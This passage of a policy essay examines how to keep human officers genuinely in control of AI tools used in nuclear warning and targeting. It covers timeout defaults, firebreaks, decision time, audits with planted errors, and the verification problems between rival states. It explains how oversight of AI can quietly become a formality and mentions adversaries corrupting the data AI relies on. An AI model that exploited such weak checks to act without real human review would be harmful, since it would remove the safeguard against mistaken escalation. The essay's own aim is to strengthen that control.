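A written rule for handling disagreements protects against improvisation under stress. It should specify who decides, what happens to the forces in the meantime, and what happens if time runs out before anyone decides.

Suppose the rule gives an officer 90 seconds to object to a program's assessment, after which the assessment goes forward as confirmed. The officer may have a formal right of approval, but the system will act without them, so they are on the loop rather than in it, whatever the policy calls their role. If the assessment instead goes forward marked "unconfirmed", the officer's silence is much less dangerous.

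A sensible default would be the action that is easiest to undo. Planners would hold back a disputed target record. Commanders would pass on a disputed warning with both opinions attached and take only reversible steps. This would delay the response to a real attack, and an enemy who knew the rule might try to cause disagreements.

Kimball proposes technical talks between nuclear states on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. One possible firebreak is to keep a planning tool physically disconnected from the network that carries launch orders. This would limit what the tool could do by itself, but its output could still persuade a person to take the same action, so the separation can't replace the other safeguards.

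#### More time

The other safeguards depend on having time to use them. By the Cold War figures, northern radars detect a land-based missile about 15 minutes after launch. If officers then confer for six minutes and the president takes seven to decide, only two minutes of the missile's 30-minute flight remain to send an order and launch. A missile fired from a nearby submarine would leave too little time for these steps.

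Kimball therefore wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If a government can still respond after an attack, its officers have time to wait for data from another sensor, question the program's output or call the other side. A mistaken warning is then much less likely to lead to a launch.

Waiting out an attack is the most demanding of these safeguards. The government needs weapons that will survive, and leaders and communications that will survive to direct them. It may also have to accept losing silo-based missiles that it could have fired. For a country that already has submarines safely at sea, though, the ability to wait seems a better use of money than faster software that saves a minute.

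### Telling a real check from a formality

Organizations can adopt all of these safeguards on paper without following them in practice. An auditor can't tell from two signatures on every form whether the signers checked anything. The auditor also needs evidence of the errors they catch.

#### Planted errors

The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that the checkers find. It also gives an estimate of how many real errors are in the data:

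- Estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found.

Suppose an auditor plants 100 errors in a copy of the database. The checkers find 80 of them, along with 40 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 50 real errors (40 ÷ 0.8), and about ten remain.

The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Swapped digits are easy to plant and fairly easy to catch. An old record of a building that has since become a school is harder to catch, so the auditor should plant errors like that too and report the results for each kind of error separately.

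Small tests are also imprecise. If checkers find 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 percent. If they find 80 of 100, the range is about 71 to 87 percent. An auditor who plants five errors a year will learn very little about one office, but could combine results from several offices that do the same work.

#### Time spent

Computer logs can show how long an officer had each record open. An officer who approved 300 records in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each. If each satellite image takes 30 seconds to open, the officer can't have looked at most of the images.

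Auditors can use review time to identify checks that were too quick to have been done properly, but a long review time doesn't prove that a check was good. In Westbrook and colleagues' study, nurses spent several minutes on each double check, yet almost none of the checks were independent. Officers who know that an auditor is measuring time can also leave a record open without reviewing it.

#### Overrides that proved right

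Advocates of human control sometimes treat overrides as proof that people are thinking for themselves. The number of overrides isn't enough. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, and a later review finds that 50 were wrong:

| | Officer accepted | Officer overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Program was right (950) | 925 | 25 |
| Program was wrong (50) | 15 | 35 |

The officer caught 70 percent of the program's 50 errors but also rejected 25 good recommendations. With the 15 errors the officer missed, that makes 40 mistakes, only 10 fewer than if the program had worked alone.

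Whether the officer is worth having depends on how serious the mistakes are. If the 25 wrong overrides only delayed good target records by a day, while the 35 right ones removed schools and hospitals from the target list, the officer was extremely valuable. The auditor also has to review a sample of the recommendations the officer accepted, because otherwise nobody will know about the 15 errors that got through.

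If an officer never overrides the program, either the program made no mistakes or the officer missed them all. Planting errors in the program's output can help show which is true. Setting a quota for overrides would be a bad solution because officers would meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

#### Attack warnings need another test

How often officers override attack warnings is a poor measure of how well they check them. Every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or Russia has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have a perfect record. The auditor has to use exercises that simulate both real attacks and false alarms.

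One good exercise would give two groups of crews the same sensor data but show one group the program's conclusion as "attack likely" and the other "attack unlikely". The crews are checking the program if both groups reach the conclusion that the data support, but not if they mostly agree with whichever conclusion they were shown. Each group needs more than one crew, since two crews can disagree for ordinary reasons.

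#### Who does the audit

Kimball wants independent audits of how nuclear states use AI tools. An auditor would need to work outside the command being audited and have access to logs, test results and officers. Without that access, an auditor can confirm that a procedure exists but not that it works. GAO had this problem in 1991, when it couldn't see the policy documents behind the American war plan.

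The results would probably have to stay secret, because a list of errors that checkers often miss would help an enemy. An elected committee could still receive them and ask why a command that reports no errors found only half of the planted ones.

### Why rivals can't check each other

Such an audit might satisfy the government that ordered it, but a rival would have no reason to believe the published summary and no good way to test it.

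Traditional arms control often relies on things outsiders can count, such as missile silos, which are large, slow to build and visible from space. The software that sends a warning to a general has none of these features. One line of code may be the only difference between a console that requires an officer's approval and one that continues without it, and the two can look exactly alike.

Governments won't show each other that code, since it could reveal weaknesses in their warning systems. Even if they did, the code could be changed soon after an inspection, just as missiles could be quickly retargeted after the 1994 detargeting pledge.

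Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of its software, a short string of characters that is calculated from the code but reveals almost nothing about it. If the state later showed the code to a trusted inspector, the inspector could confirm that it matched. But the fingerprint can't show that the military is running that code instead of another version.

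Verifying what people do would be harder still. An inspector could watch an officer question a program carefully during an exercise and still not be certain what the officer would do during a war. States may also have reasons to understate their automation, or to exaggerate it to make a threat more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz's work suggests.

These doubts matter because even false beliefs about automation can be dangerous. Shanahan notes that the perception alone that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing. A government that thinks its rival's computer will launch on a warning has a reason to act first in a crisis.

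### What states could still do

Confidence-building measures make states' intentions clearer without proving every claim those states make. The simplest would be for China, Russia and India to add "informing" to their pledges, as Pakistan has in effect done. They could also agree on what the word covers, since Russia has complained about undefined terms. A shared list of the steps from sensor to order would be a good start.

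Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks. A rival couldn't check most of what they reported, but false reports would carry some risk because intelligence services or defectors may expose them. Officials who must answer the same questions each year may also discover that they don't know the answers.

States could also share their methods without revealing their results. For example, American and Chinese officers could compare how they plant errors in training, how long their watches last and what they do when two systems disagree, but keep their detection rates secret. Bessent expects the two countries to share testing practices, which could include these, though he was talking about advanced models in general.

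The incident channel could be more useful if it reaches warning center staff directly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, but a notice is useless if it stops at a ministry, as Norway's apparently did in 1995. Diplomats should test the new channel by sending practice messages and measuring how long each takes to reach a warning center.

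The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that an adversary could corrupt the data that AI systems rely on. Nuclear states could promise not to tamper with each other's warning data. Nobody could fully verify such a promise, but each side would have a selfish reason to keep it, since a rival that trusts its own sensors is less likely to fire by mistake.

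Some of the conditions for a careful check are easier to observe than the check itself. Satellites can show whether bombers are standing loaded on a runway, and inspectors can confirm that a warhead isn't on a missile. These observations don't prove that an officer will question the computer, but if a state needs hours or days to prepare its weapons, its rival can be more confident that someone will have time to do so. Agreements to keep weapons at lower readiness are hard to reach at the moment because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.
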